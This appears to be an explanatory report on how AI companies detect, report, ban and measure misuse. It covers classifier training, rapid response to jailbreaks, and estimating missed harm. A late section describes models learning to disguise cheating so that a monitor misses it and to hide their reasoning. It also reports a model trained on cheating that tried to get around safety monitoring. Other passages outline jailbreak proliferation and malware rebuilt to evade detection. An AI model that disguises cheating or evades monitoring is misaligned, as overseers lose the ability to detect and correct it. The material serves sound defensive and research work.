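The evidence from Tumbler Ridge supports no longer requiring a named target or date for a report when trained reviewers have read the conversations and are alarmed. It gives much less support to reporting every classifier flag for violence, which would greatly increase false reports. Outsiders can't easily judge whether OpenAI's new criteria strike a reasonable balance, because OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives figures for government data requests and child safety reports but not for referrals of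 violent users.

### Fixed duties to report

Child sexual abuse material is different because US law leaves companies little discretion. They must report apparent child sexual exploitation to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), according to *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*. The law does not require them to search for it. A report may include the illegal content and information about the user and the child, according to OpenAI. NCMEC reviews the report before sending it to the police.

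OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026, about 700 a day. If people spent five minutes on each, these reports alone would occupy about ten reviewers. Much of the detection is easier than judging a threat, because software can compare an uploaded image's fingerprint, called a hash, with the hashes of known abuse images. New images and written material have no stored hash, so they still need a classifier or a person.

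The number of reports is a poor measure of the number of offenders. One user or image can lead to several reports, and the total can rise because a company improved its detection or changed its criteria. One Anthropic customer accounted for more than 100,000 of the violations found through self-assessment.

A fixed duty to report works well for child sexual abuse material because the offence usually consists of material that already exists, whereas a reviewer of violent conversations has to predict what somebody will do. No equivalent of NCMEC filters reports of possible violence before they reach the police, so the company has to filter them.

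The European Union has nevertheless written a broader duty into law. Article 18 of its Digital Services Act requires hosting services to inform the authorities promptly if they learn of information that makes them suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety. The duty covers crimes that are likely to take place, even if they are not imminent. The Act was written for services that store content for their users, and a private conversation with a model does not fit that description perfectly.

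Canada is considering its own rules. In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, Owen and Hayes argue that the government should bring consumer chatbots under the revised law immediately. British Columbia's attorney general has asked for a change to the Criminal Code, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat* (2026).

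### Signs of suicide risk

When a user may be at risk of suicide, the model normally responds first, within the conversation. ChatGPT offers local crisis lines, encourages the user to contact a professional or someone they trust, and in the most serious cases directs them to emergency services. Anthropic worked with ThroughLine, which provides online crisis support, on how Claude should respond. Anthropic wanted to prevent Claude from misreading such conversations or refusing to engage, since a refusal could leave the person with nobody to talk to.

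OpenAI has treated danger to the user differently from danger to others. In August 2025, it wrote that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police because conversations with ChatGPT are so private. It began to involve families that autumn. A parent can link an account to a teenager's, and if the system and trained reviewers find possible signs of acute distress, OpenAI may alert the parent by email, text message or phone notification. Parents cannot read the conversations and receive only the information needed to support the teenager's safety. In April 2026, OpenAI said it would soon let adults name a trusted contact to receive similar alerts.

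Human review reduces false alerts to parents but delays real ones, which matters when a teenager's life may depend on a response within the hour. Alerting a parent can also make things worse if the parent is causing the distress. Parents receive no alert if their teenager's account is not linked to theirs.

Self-harm and violence are hard to handle separately when one person shows signs of both. The judge in the Tumbler Ridge cases wrote that the shooter had told ChatGPT she was a minor with mental health problems. A company that sends the two kinds of flag to separate teams needs a way for each team to see what the other has found.

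### After a ban

A ban removes an account, but an organised group can open another or steal one. In one operation described in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, software created accounts on exchanges and marketplaces, got them through identity checks and saved them for later. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* therefore lists other work besides the ban. Investigators study what the users did and, where possible, identify them. They then use the findings to improve the company's safeguards and share what they learned with governments, other companies and the public.

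In one example from the threat report, Anthropic banned a Chinese-speaking espionage group, then added monitoring to find and ban related activity. In another, involving suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data for ransom, it also contacted governments, industry partners and the victims. One of them had taken data belonging to about 200 customers of a single software company. Closing that person's account did not recover the data or shut out anyone who already had working passwords, so the victims needed to be told about the theft.

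Another group tricked an AI vendor's automated test system into giving up its access keys for several AI providers, then tried similar techniques on about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. AI companies need to warn one another about such attacks, because a warning after the first one could have protected the rest, but only if it reached them within days.

Anthropic publishes technical traces of attacks, such as the internet addresses that attackers used, so that other organisations can search their own records for them. These traces can go out of date quickly. For example, a group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage had AI agents check whether security products recognised its malicious software and rebuild the software until the products no longer recognised it. Descriptions of how a group works should stay useful for longer. Anthropic also studied methods more broadly by classifying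 the techniques behind 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and it published some of the results in Verizon's annual report on data breaches.

Stolen access makes bans harder to get right. One activist ran a month-long hacking campaign entirely on other people's API keys, mixing the attacks with the owners' legitimate traffic. If a company bans the account behind a stolen key, it cuts off the victim of the theft. Cancelling the key and alerting the owner stops the thief with much less damage, but the reviewer first has to recognise that two people are using the same account.

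### Notice and appeal

Even careful reviewers will ban some innocent users. Suppose reviewers correctly judge 95% of harmful cases and 95% of harmless ones, and the company bans the user in every case they judge harmful. From the 500 flags in the worked example, the company would correctly ban about 81 users and wrongly ban about 21, so about one in five bans would be a mistake.

OpenAI sometimes warns users before taking further action. It also allows appeals and reviews each one to confirm the outcome. Anthropic also issues warnings, closes accounts in severe cases and has an appeal form. A useful notice has to tell users roughly which rule they are accused of breaking so that they can respond. Details of the exchange that triggered the flag would help an innocent user even more, but they would also help an attacker avoid detection next time.

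The EU's Digital Services Act sets minimum rights for users of the services it covers. A provider must give reasons when it suspends an account. Online platforms, apart from the smallest companies, must also let users complain for free for at least six months, and may not decide complaints by automated means alone. A user whose complaint fails can take the dispute to an independent certified body, but that body's decision does not bind the company. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers ChatGPT and says users may challenge "certain moderation decisions" through these procedures. The United States has no comparable general law, so a banned user there depends mostly on the company's own terms.

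An appeal works best if the second reviewer reads the case before seeing the first reviewer's conclusion. Otherwise, the second may defer to the first, just as the first deferred to the classifier. The company can restore a banned account within minutes, but an appeal comes too late to undo the harm of a report to the police, who already have the person's name.

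## Training the classifiers and learning from what was caught

When a reviewer dismisses a flag or an appeal succeeds, the company gains an example that can help correct the classifier. But the company has to train the first version before there are any flags to review, which requires a written policy on what the classifier should and should not catch.

### From a policy to labelled examples

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) includes the policy, or "constitution", behind one of Anthropic's early classifiers, meant to catch help with chemical weapons. The forbidden list covers acquiring, producing and delivering certain chemicals. The much longer permitted list includes ordinary chemistry, such as that of baking, and everyday subjects such as gardening. It also includes harmful requests unrelated to chemistry, such as phishing scams, because this classifier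 was not supposed to catch them.

Some permitted entries use words from the forbidden list in harmless contexts, such as purifying natural gas, scaling up agriculture and "increasing concentration when working". A classifier that reacted to the word "purification" alone would get such examples wrong in training and have to learn a better rule.

The policy becomes data in three steps.

1. A model trained to answer without refusing writes requests for every category on both lists, then writes answers to them. The category supplies the label, so nobody has to read the example to label it.
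2. Another model removes accidental refusals, which would otherwise enter the data as examples of harmful answers.
3. Software and models rewrite each example by translating it, paraphrasing it, placing it in a known jailbreak template or combining several such changes. The label stays the same.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used an early version of this data, written by Claude 3.5 models, for their study of cheap first stages. Half of its roughly 70,000 prompts were harmful, unlike real traffic, and this changes what a score means. Suppose a classifier is perfectly calibrated on such a balanced set and gives an exchange a 99% chance of being harmful. The evidence then favours harm by 99 to 1. If only one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, the real chance is

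99 × 0.0001 ÷ (99 × 0.0001 + 0.9999) ≈ 1%

A company therefore has to set the threshold using ordinary traffic, whatever the raw scores suggest.

Harmless examples also help a classifier catch more attacks. When Sharma and colleagues added the synthetic harmless examples to a general pool of ordinary text, robustness improved by more than 40% because the classifier could better separate harmful text from harmless text. It gave harmless chemistry lower scores, so the team could lower the threshold without causing more false alarms.

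A longer permitted list was also one of several changes that made the system usable. The prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The improved method, applied to the same policy, refused about 1.7%. (The 0.38% quoted earlier was for the narrower chemical weapons policy.)

The chemical weapons classifiers still wrongly flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a graduate-level test, compared with 1.5% of those in MMLU, a general knowledge test. Sharma and colleagues attribute the higher rate mainly to the classifiers' limited ability, since larger classifiers generally did better. The permitted list may also have contributed, because most of its chemistry is at household or school level.

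Matched examples can also correct mistakes that a classifier learns from real data. Markov and colleagues found that their classifier labeled "all immigrants" as hateful, possibly because 17 of the 21 training examples containing it were hateful. They added synthetic sentences that applied the same insult to a group of people in one version and to an object, such as a black blanket, in another. With 69,000 synthetic examples, the score for detecting hateful content rose from 0.417 to 0.551 on a measure that combines precision and recall, where 1 is perfect.

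More synthetic data can also make a classifier worse. Performance fell when Markov and colleagues added a lot of it with labels inferred from the prompts. Sharma and colleagues left out attacks generated by automated red-teaming from their later training set because the supposedly harmless examples were too close to the forbidden categories.

Tests on more synthetic data may not reveal such problems. In the study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, classifiers that reused most of a large model had noticeably higher loss on the synthetic validation set than fully trained classifiers that did equally well on the final tests. A team choosing by validation loss alone would have rejected good classifiers.

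### When labellers disagree

Real exchanges don't come with a category, so people have to label them, and the labellers often disagree. Suppose two labellers each label 10% of borderline cases contrary to the policy's intended meaning, independently of each other. They agree on 82% of these cases (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If the company treats one labeller's verdicts as the truth, even a perfect classifier will appear to be wrong in 10% of these cases.

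A classifier can still become more accurate than the individual labellers, because their random mistakes partly cancel out over many examples. This does not correct mistakes that the labellers share. If they all treat a quoted threat as a real one, for example, they agree perfectly and the classifier learns the mistake.

Markov and colleagues tried to prevent this with detailed subcategories, including one for hate speech quoted in order to comment on it. In regular calibration sessions, they reviewed cases where labellers and auditors had disagreed, then added examples and clearer definitions to the instructions.

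When harm is rare, even occasional labelling mistakes are serious. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of 100,000 contains about ten harmful exchanges. Labellers who correctly label 99.9% of harmless exchanges would still mark about 100 of them as harmful, so about 91% of the examples labelled harmful would be wrong.

OpenAI's team audited selected groups of labels rather than a random sample. In each category, auditors checked ten examples that labellers had marked as harmful and ten that the classifier scored above 50%. Auditors can find labellers' false alarms in the first group and harm that labellers missed in the second, but they cannot find harm that both the labellers and the classifier missed.

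The team also split the training data in half, trained a model on each half and used it to check the other half's labels. Auditors examined a random sample of the disagreements. If more than 30% of the sampled labels were wrong, people relabelled every example where a model had disagreed with the label. This method finds isolated mistakes well, but if both halves contained the same misreading, both models would reproduce it.

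### Labels from a larger classifier

A company can also have a large classifier label data for a small one. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on the scores of a classifier based on Claude Sonnet 4. These scores are soft labels, meaning probabilities instead of a plain yes or no. For a soft label *q* and a probe score *p*, the basic training penalty is

−q × ln p − (1 − q) × ln(1 − p)

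It is smallest when p = q, so the probe learns to be uncertain where the larger classifier is uncertain. In practice, the original yes-or-no labels worked about as well. Training on more than about a quarter of the full dataset did not improve the probe.

The larger classifier's main advantage may therefore be that it can label data whose category isn't already known, such as real traffic. But a classifier trained on those labels also learns to miss what the larger one misses, as in Anthropic's training for self-assessment.

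### One turn of the loop

After release, flags and complaints provide material for the next version. One turn of the loop has seven steps.

1. Collect confirmed and dismissed flags, successful appeals, user complaints and attacks reported by testers.
2. Choose which cases to label, because people can read only a small fraction of the traffic.
3. Label them under the current policy, with a second opinion on difficult cases.
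4. Retrain the classifier on the old and new examples together, so that it does not lose what it learned before.
5. Reset the threshold.
6. Compare the new version with the old one on the same cases.
7. Release the new version, and keep the old one in case something goes wrong.

Retraining can correct gaps in the policy as well as individual mistakes. In early experiments, Sharma and colleagues found subjects that a classifier refused too often, added them to the list of permitted subjects and generated new training examples. The classifier then learned from many harmless cases on each subject instead of only the few that users had complained about.

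The threshold needs resetting because the new classifier's scores may be higher or lower overall. If the old classifier flagged 0.05% of traffic at a threshold of 0.5 and the new one flags 0.2% at the same threshold, the new one will probably catch more attacks even if it is no better at distinguishing them from harmless traffic. The two can be compared fairly when their thresholds are set to give the same rate of false alarms.

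Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for their input and output classifiers. They kept the one that caught the most attacks without exceeding the false alarm limit for any of three sets of requests. The limit was 0.5% for longer conversations from WildChat, and 5% for both single WildChat questions and OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that look harmful.

An updated classifier can catch more attacks overall and still have a new weakness. Suppose the old version catches 900 of 1,000 test attacks and the new one catches 930. The new version may catch 50 attacks that the old one missed, but miss 20 that the old one caught. If those 20 all use the same method, an attacker who finds that method can reliably get past the new version. Sharma and colleagues recommend regression tests, which check whether a new version has become worse at stopping a particular type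 of attack.

The test cases also have to differ from the training data. Cunningham and colleagues tested only on exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not in the training data, because one person's attacks often resemble each other.

### Choosing what to label

Markov and colleagues used active learning to pick the examples most worth labelling. Their system selected some at random, some from those with high scores for a type of harm, and some from those with scores closest to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain.

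In an experiment, they began with 6,000 labelled public examples. In each of three rounds, the current classifier scored 500,000 examples of production traffic, and the team labelled about 2,000 of them. They ran the whole experiment twice, once with active learning and once with random selection. Applied to 2,000 labels, the reported rates give these numbers:

| Type of content | Expected with random selection | Expected with active learning |
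|---|---|---|
| Any harmful content | 69 | 809 |
| Extremely graphic violence | 5 | 85 |
| Self-harm | 2 | 37 |
| Hateful threats | 0.6 | 13 |

With random selection, a labeller could finish a whole round without seeing a hateful threat. Active learning also produced a better classifier than random selection in every category after three rounds.

The team sampled traffic sources in proportion to the square root of their size, to give smaller sources extra weight. A source 100 times as large as another got only ten times the weight. For harms that were still too rare, a model wrote new examples based on the few known ones, and people labelled the results.

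Selecting outputs with high or uncertain scores finds only attacks that the classifier already partly recognises. An attack that it confidently scores as harmless falls into neither group, so the random selection matters even though it produces few harmful examples.

### Rapid response to a new attack

The ordinary feedback loop is slow when a jailbreak is already spreading. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposes learning to block a whole class of attacks from one or a few examples.

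They tested the idea on six attack strategies and three guarded models. For each strategy, a language model summarised how the observed attack worked, then wrote variants of it for other harmful requests, 1,000 in all. The researchers call this jailbreak proliferation. They retrained the guard model on these variants and ordinary requests, then reset its threshold to keep the original refusal rate.

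With one observed example of each strategy, new attacks of the same kind succeeded 99.6% less often on average. Modified versions of the strategies, such as a disguise that used a different code, succeeded 93.6% less often. Automatically written text patterns also worked well against the original strategies but much less well against the modified ones. Generating more variants helped the retrained guard far more than using a more capable model to write them.

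The method starts only after somebody notices an attack, and Peng and colleagues assumed that the company could recognise successful attacks by analysing outputs afterwards. If offline monitoring misses a new jailbreak, the company has no examples of it to use for retraining, however fast the retraining is.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a test on about 16,000 prompts from the company's red-teaming. Anthropic split the prompts by date, generated variants of the earlier half and trained a new classifier on them. The success rate of attacks in the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Creating the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, although deployment could add days.

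The result probably overstates the protection against determined attackers. The people who wrote the later prompts were attacking the old system, so they had no chance to adapt to the new one. Some people may also have contributed to both halves. The new classifier wrongly flagged 21.5% of questions on a graduate-level biology test, up from 17.9%. Anthropic thought that training on additional harmless examples of advanced biology could probably reduce this.

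The company expected to fix many weaknesses within one to ten days, but allowed weeks or months for those that required a new kind of defence. It also predicted that an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. If such attacks appear one at a time, the share of days on which one is available is roughly

share of days = days to fix ÷ days between discoveries

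If a new vulnerability appears every 50 days, taking five days to fix each one leaves users exposed 10% of the time, and taking 20 days leaves them exposed 40% of the time.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that it knew of no publicly available universal jailbreak since the upgraded classifiers launched in May 2025. It said that fixing universal jailbreaks found privately had taken longer than it hoped, but that it had fixed all except the most recent. It did not say how long the fixes took. Training takes under an hour, so the delay probably comes from understanding the attack, testing for side effects and deploying the new version. Before releasing a significant change, the company generally runs a dedicated bug bounty, which pays outsiders to attack the new system.

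A company responding to several attacks also has to decide which to fix first. In 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. It scores each jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest rating, whatever its other scores.

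Attackers can also generate variants automatically. According to Anthropic, government testers in the US and UK built a system that repeatedly improved an attack until a weak jailbreak became a universal one. Anthropic used the result to improve its safeguards. A classifier trained only on variants of the original weak jailbreak might not have stopped the universal one.

### When only flagged cases receive labels

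Flagged exchanges are a convenient source of training data, but they include none of the harmful exchanges the classifier missed. Suppose 80 of a day's 100 harmful exchanges are direct requests and 20 are disguised in a new way. If the classifier catches 90% of the direct requests and 5% of the disguised ones, the flagged exchanges will include 72 direct requests and only 1 disguised one.

| | Direct | Disguised | Total |
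|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful exchanges | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Flagged and labelled | 72 | 1 | 73 |
| Missed and unlabelled | 8 | 19 | 27 |

Disguised requests make up 20% of the harm but only 1.4% of the harmful examples available for retraining. The classifier's recall is 100% when measured on the company's own labels, because the company only knows about the harmful exchanges that the classifier caught.

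Suppose there are 100 harmful exchanges a day, and retraining raises recall on direct requests to 95% but leaves recall on disguised ones at 5%. If 20 of the 100 requests are disguised, the classifier catches 77. If the disguise then spreads to half of them, it catches only 50. Confirmed cases fall by about a third, so misuse appears to be declining even though the number of harmful exchanges is the same.

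User feedback makes the imbalance worse because users don't complain about harm the classifier missed, so nearly all their corrections train it to flag less. Reviewers' mistakes can have the same effect. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that people reviewing its training environments, the simulated tasks in which models practise, had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives. Training a monitor on such verdicts would teach it to miss the same problems.

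Selective labelling can also affect test data. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues chose their human-written test attacks from those whose answers the earlier system's output classifier had labelled harmful. If the classifier missed a harmful answer, the attack that produced it could not enter the test this way.

The remedy is to label a random share of unflagged traffic. With 27 harmful exchanges among nearly a million others, people working without automated help would have to read about 37,000 exchanges, on average, to find each harmful one.

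A stronger offline classifier can do most of the reading. Suppose it checks a random 10% of the unflagged traffic, recognises half of the harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. People then have to read about 100 cases a day, which takes a little over eight hours, and they find about one disguised request. That is roughly as many as the ordinary flags provide, and a single example is enough to start generating variants. The company should still have people read a small random sample directly, because the offline classifier has blind spots of its own. (Such a sample can also provide an estimate of how much harm the system misses.)

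Privacy rules may limit this remedy. A company's terms may let it train safety models on flagged conversations but not on the rest. Sharma and colleagues collected their pool of harmless examples through outside contractors instead of using production data. Such a pool protects users' privacy but may not include new uses or attacks.

### When users and rules change

A classifier can get worse even if nobody changes it, because traffic changes. This is called drift. New products bring longer inputs and unfamiliar kinds of harmless work, and attackers abandon methods that stop working.

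A benchmark needs dates to measure how well a classifier detects later attacks. If researchers split attacks at random, copies of a later attack can appear in both the training and test sets, and the classifier seems to predict something it has already seen. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. The jailbreaks come from archived copies of a website that published new ones, so researchers can train on one month and test on the next.

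Because regular human labelling is expensive, the same paper proposes retraining a detector on its own verdicts. This could work well when attacks change gradually, because the detector still recognises a slightly altered attack, and training on it makes the next small change easier to detect.

A sudden change is more dangerous. In the example above, the classifier would label one disguised request harmful and the other 19 harmless. Training on flags alone would leave the 19 misses out of the data, whereas self-labelling would add them as examples of safe behaviour. The classifier could then become more confident in its mistake. Labels from people or a different detector can correct this, especially for cases unlike anything in the training data.

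The rules a classifier enforces can change, as can the traffic it monitors. Anthropic's cybersecurity policy for Fable 5, for example, aims to block searches for software flaws that other widely available models could not easily find. As those models improve, a request that was forbidden can become permitted. The company then has to find and relabel the affected examples, because training on the old labels would make the classifier apply an outdated rule. This is easier with synthetic data, because the company can change the policy and generate a new set.

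### Why a monitor should not become a reward

The monitor's verdicts can also be used to train the monitored model to avoid flagged behaviour. This is risky because the model may learn to continue the behaviour without being flagged.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes behaviour that earned a high reward more likely. Suppose a model can cheat on a programming test, either openly or in a way that looks like honest work. Success earns a reward of 1. Honest work succeeds 30% of the time, while cheating always succeeds but earns zero if the monitor flags it.

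| Behaviour | Chance of a flag | Average reward without the monitor | Average reward with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Open cheating | 90% | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Disguised cheating | 10% | 1.0 | 0.9 |

Disguising its cheating gains the model nothing unless the monitor is part of the reward, in which case disguised cheating gets by far the highest reward. If the model switches from open to disguised cheating, the monitor flags 10% of attempts instead of 90%, even though the model cheats just as often. The developer can then no longer rely on the monitor to reveal that the cheating has continued.

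The risk is especially serious for a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning, because the model can change what it writes without changing what it does. Anthropic tries not to train on this reasoning, out of concern that doing so teaches a model to hide its actual reasoning. But it found that software errors had caused a fraction of its training runs to do so. In April 2026, it stopped all changes to its production training environments for about a month, rebuilt the system and added technical protections against a repeat.

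Another incident shows how a model can satisfy a reward without learning the intended behaviour. During the training of Claude Mythos Preview, a reward meant to encourage honesty led the model to add many disclaimers. The model also began writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that never mentioned one. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the environments.

Rewarding a model for cheating can also lead it to try to evade monitoring. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which cheating had occurred or was possible. In later simulations, the model repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat. This suggests that keeping the monitor out of the reward is not enough if the tasks still reward cheating. The experiment does not measure the effect in the table, because it tested flawed tasks rather than a monitor used as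 a reward.

In its higher-risk training environments, Anthropic deployed a classifier similar to its live monitor for evaluations, modified to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. The company did not explain the modification. Discarding flagged attempts would remove the penalty, but some incentive to evade the classifier would remain because disguised cheating would still enter training with its full reward.

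A safer use of a flag is to alert a person, who then repairs the task so that cheating no longer earns a reward. During the April freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its production training environments for problems including cheating and broken tasks, and reinstated them only after fixing them.

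## Estimating how much harmful output goes undetected

A company can count the harmful exchanges that its reviewers confirm, but not the ones that no stage flagged. To find its recall on real traffic, it first has to estimate the number of misses:

recall = confirmed cases ÷ (confirmed cases + estimated misses)

Precision is much easier to estimate than recall, because reviewers only have to check a random sample of flags. A filter can have high accuracy but very low recall. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, built a filter that removed online comments containing any of ten keywords. It classified nearly 95% of 1.7 million comments correctly but caught only 33% of the toxic ones. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation without defining the word, so a platform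 could report a figure like the 95% without disclosing its filter's recall.

### Random audits and the rule of three

The simplest way to estimate misses is to have people read a random sample of unflagged exchanges. If a share *p* of these exchanges is harmful, the chance that *n* checks find nothing is (1 − p)^n. The largest *p* that still gives a 5% chance of a clean audit is

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

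By the rule of three, if *n* random checks find no harm, the company can be 95% confident that the rate of harm is below about 3/*n*.

A clean audit of 3,000 exchanges therefore puts the rate below 0.1%, which still allows up to 1,000 missed cases in a million, ten times the total harmful exchanges assumed in the earlier worked example. The two-stage cascade in that example caught about 85 a day, so even with a clean audit, its recall could be anywhere from 8% to 100%.

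To show that the cascade misses no more than 15 cases a day, people would have to read 200,000 exchanges and find no missed cases. At five minutes each, that would take nearly 17,000 hours. If the cascade misses 14 or 15 cases a day, as in the example, they would probably find at least one, because a sample of that size contains about three on average.

The rule gives an upper limit, which can be far above the true rate. The rule is also common in drug safety, where *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that it can make an unobserved side effect look more frequent than it is. An audit of 300 exchanges that finds no harm gives a limit of 1% simply because the audit is small. The limit also assumes that the auditors recognise harm when they read it. If they recognise only half of the harmful exchanges, the limit doubles to 6/n.

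Estimating a rate takes many more labels than putting an upper limit on it. Wei and colleagues calculate that estimating a rate of 1% to within a fifth of its value, with 95% confidence, takes about 9,500 labels, and a rate of 0.1% takes about 96,000. By the same formula, estimating the rate of the cascade's misses would take 6.6 million labels, which is more than six days of the service's entire traffic.

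### Checking more of the suspicious traffic

Auditors can learn more from the same number of checks if they concentrate on exchanges that scored just below the threshold, where misses are likely to be common. This is a form of stratified sampling. They divide the unflagged traffic into groups by score, check a random sample from each, and scale each result up to the size of its group:

estimated misses = Σ over groups h of [ N(h) × x(h) ÷ n(h) ]

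N(h) is the number of unflagged exchanges in group *h*, n(h) is the number that auditors check, and x(h) is the number they find harmful.

Suppose a service has a million unflagged exchanges, of which 1,000 are harmful, and 800 of those are among the 20,000 exchanges with the highest scores. An audit might produce this result:

| Score | Unflagged exchanges | Checked | Found harmful | Estimated misses |
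|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 20,000 | 660 | 26 | 788 |
| Lower | 980,000 | 2,340 | 1 | 419 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 3,000 | 27 | 1,207 |

Without the scaling, 27 cases in 3,000 checks would give an estimate of 9,000 misses. The scaled estimate is right on average and has a standard error of about 330. A simple random audit of 3,000 exchanges would have a standard error of about 580, and it would need about 9,300 checks to match the stratified audit's standard error.

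The best way to divide the checks is to make each group's number of checks proportional to N(h) × √[p(h) × (1 − p(h))], where p(h) is the share of the group that is harmful. In this example, the high-scoring group gets 22% of the checks although it contains only 2% of the traffic. Auditors don't know these shares in advance, so Wei and colleagues recommend estimating them from a small pilot sample. On the toxic comments, the best version of their method needed about half as many labels as random sampling.

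Wei and colleagues also applied the method to personal attacks on six Reddit forums, using 400 labels per forum. Moderators had removed at most about 10% of the attacks on r/politics and 84% on r/legaladvice. These are upper limits because the researchers could not see the removed comments and assumed that every one was an attack.

In the table, one harmful exchange in the lower group adds 419 to the estimate. If the auditors had not drawn it, the estimate would have been 788, and by the rule of three the lower group could still have contained about 1,250 misses. Stratified sampling therefore helps least with attacks that the classifier confidently scores as harmless, like most of those GuardChain missed. The company can sort the traffic by another detector's score instead. A poor choice of detector wastes labels but does not bias the estimate, because people still check a random sample of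 every group.

The image-sharing company Pinterest has used a version of this method daily for over a year. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how it gives each item its own chance of selection instead of using groups:

sampling weight = views × (risk score + a small constant)

The system then divides each result by the item's chance of selection. The constant gives even the lowest-scoring items some chance of selection, since reweighting can't account for items that auditors could never have drawn.

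### Comparing what two detectors catch

In capture-recapture, a method from ecology, researchers catch and mark some animals, release them, and estimate the population from the share of marked animals in a second catch. A company can estimate its total number of harmful outputs in the same way, using two detectors.

Suppose detector A finds 60 cases that reviewers confirm, detector B finds 50, and 30 of these are the same. B caught half of A's cases. If it catches half of all cases, its 50 are half of the total:

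total = 60 × 50 ÷ 30 = 100

The two detectors together found 80 cases, so about 20 escaped both. *Hepatitis A surveillance*, which compares two disease registers, uses a version of this formula that is less biased when the numbers are small:

total = (60 + 1) × (50 + 1) ÷ (30 + 1) − 1 ≈ 99

The estimate's 95% confidence interval runs from about 84 to 115. The method needs only 80 confirmed cases and no audit of unflagged traffic, but it assumes that A catching a case doesn't change the probability that B catches it.

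That assumption fails if some cases are easier for both detectors to catch. Suppose 100 harmful exchanges are plain and 100 are disguised. Each detector catches 70% of the plain ones and 10% of the disguised ones.

| | Actual cases | Caught by A | Caught by B | Caught by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100 | 70 | 70 | 49 |
| Disguised | 100 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Total | 200 | 80 | 80 | 50 |

The formula gives 80 × 80 ÷ 50 = 128. The detectors have found 110 cases between them, so the company would believe it had missed 18 when it had really missed 90. Another thousand exchanges that neither detector could recognise would not change any of the observed numbers.

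Two language models are particularly likely to share blind spots. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language models judged 84 cases that a specialised judging model had confidently got wrong. They repeated its error in 218 of their 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected by chance. Two classifiers trained on the same examples could share even more blind spots.

A review of French health databases, *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, recommends using at least three sources, because researchers need a third to assess how far the other two depend on each other. An AI company could use reports from victims or outside investigators as the third. These reports don't depend on a model recognising harmful text, although they probably cover only the kinds of misuse that outsiders notice.

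In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) tested the method by counting AI agents' actions in a setting where the true count was available. The count was estimated from three incomplete records: the agents' own traces, the access logs of the system they used, and the state in which they left that system. Theodoro repeatedly shut down the software that forwarded the first two records, so that they lost entries as they might in practice. The 95% interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs (97%), or 90% of runs if another 23 planned runs that had integrity problems are counted as failures. Without the third record, the interval contained the true count in only 10 of the 277 runs.

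In a simulation, Theodoro made the logs lose 20% more entries for actions that left no visible trace in the final state. The capture-recapture interval then contained the true count only 19% of the time, yet it was hardly wider than before. A company using capture-recapture to estimate missed misuse could get a similarly misleading interval and would have no true count to check it against. The company's estimate is more useful as a rough minimum than as an estimate of total misuse, especially if both detectors are language models.

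### Correcting a judge's error rates

A language model can read far more unflagged traffic than people can, but it makes mistakes in both directions. If it has recall *R* and false positive rate *F*, the share of exchanges it flags is R × true rate + F × (1 − true rate). Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen formula, which comes from medical screening:

true rate = (flagged share − F) ÷ (R − F)

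Suppose a judge with 80% recall and a 0.2% false positive rate flags 280 of 100,000 unflagged exchanges:

true rate = (0.28% − 0.2%) ÷ (80% − 0.2%) ≈ 0.1%

The sample contains about 100 harmful exchanges, of which the judge caught 80. The other 200 flags are false alarms.

When harm is rare, the correction is very sensitive to the false positive rate. If the company measured the 0.2% on 10,000 harmless exchanges, the true rate could be from about 0.11% to 0.29%, and the number of harmful exchanges could be from 0 to about 210. In the worked example, the cascade misses about 15 harmful exchanges in a million, so the company would have to know the judge's false positive rate to within a few in a million. Dobi and colleagues therefore write Pinterest's instructions for its labelling model mainly to minimise false positives.

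Having people check everything the judge flags avoids this problem. Suppose the judge is the offline classifier from the retraining example, which checks a random 10% of the unflagged traffic and has 50% recall. If people confirm 22 of its flags in 30 days, then

estimated misses = 22 ÷ (0.10 × 0.50) = 440

The cascade would have caught about 2,565 cases in the same period, so its recall would be about 85%. Chance alone could put the number of misses between about 260 and 620. The estimate also depends on the judge's recall for the cases the cascade missed. If that recall were 25% instead of 50%, the estimate would be 880 misses.

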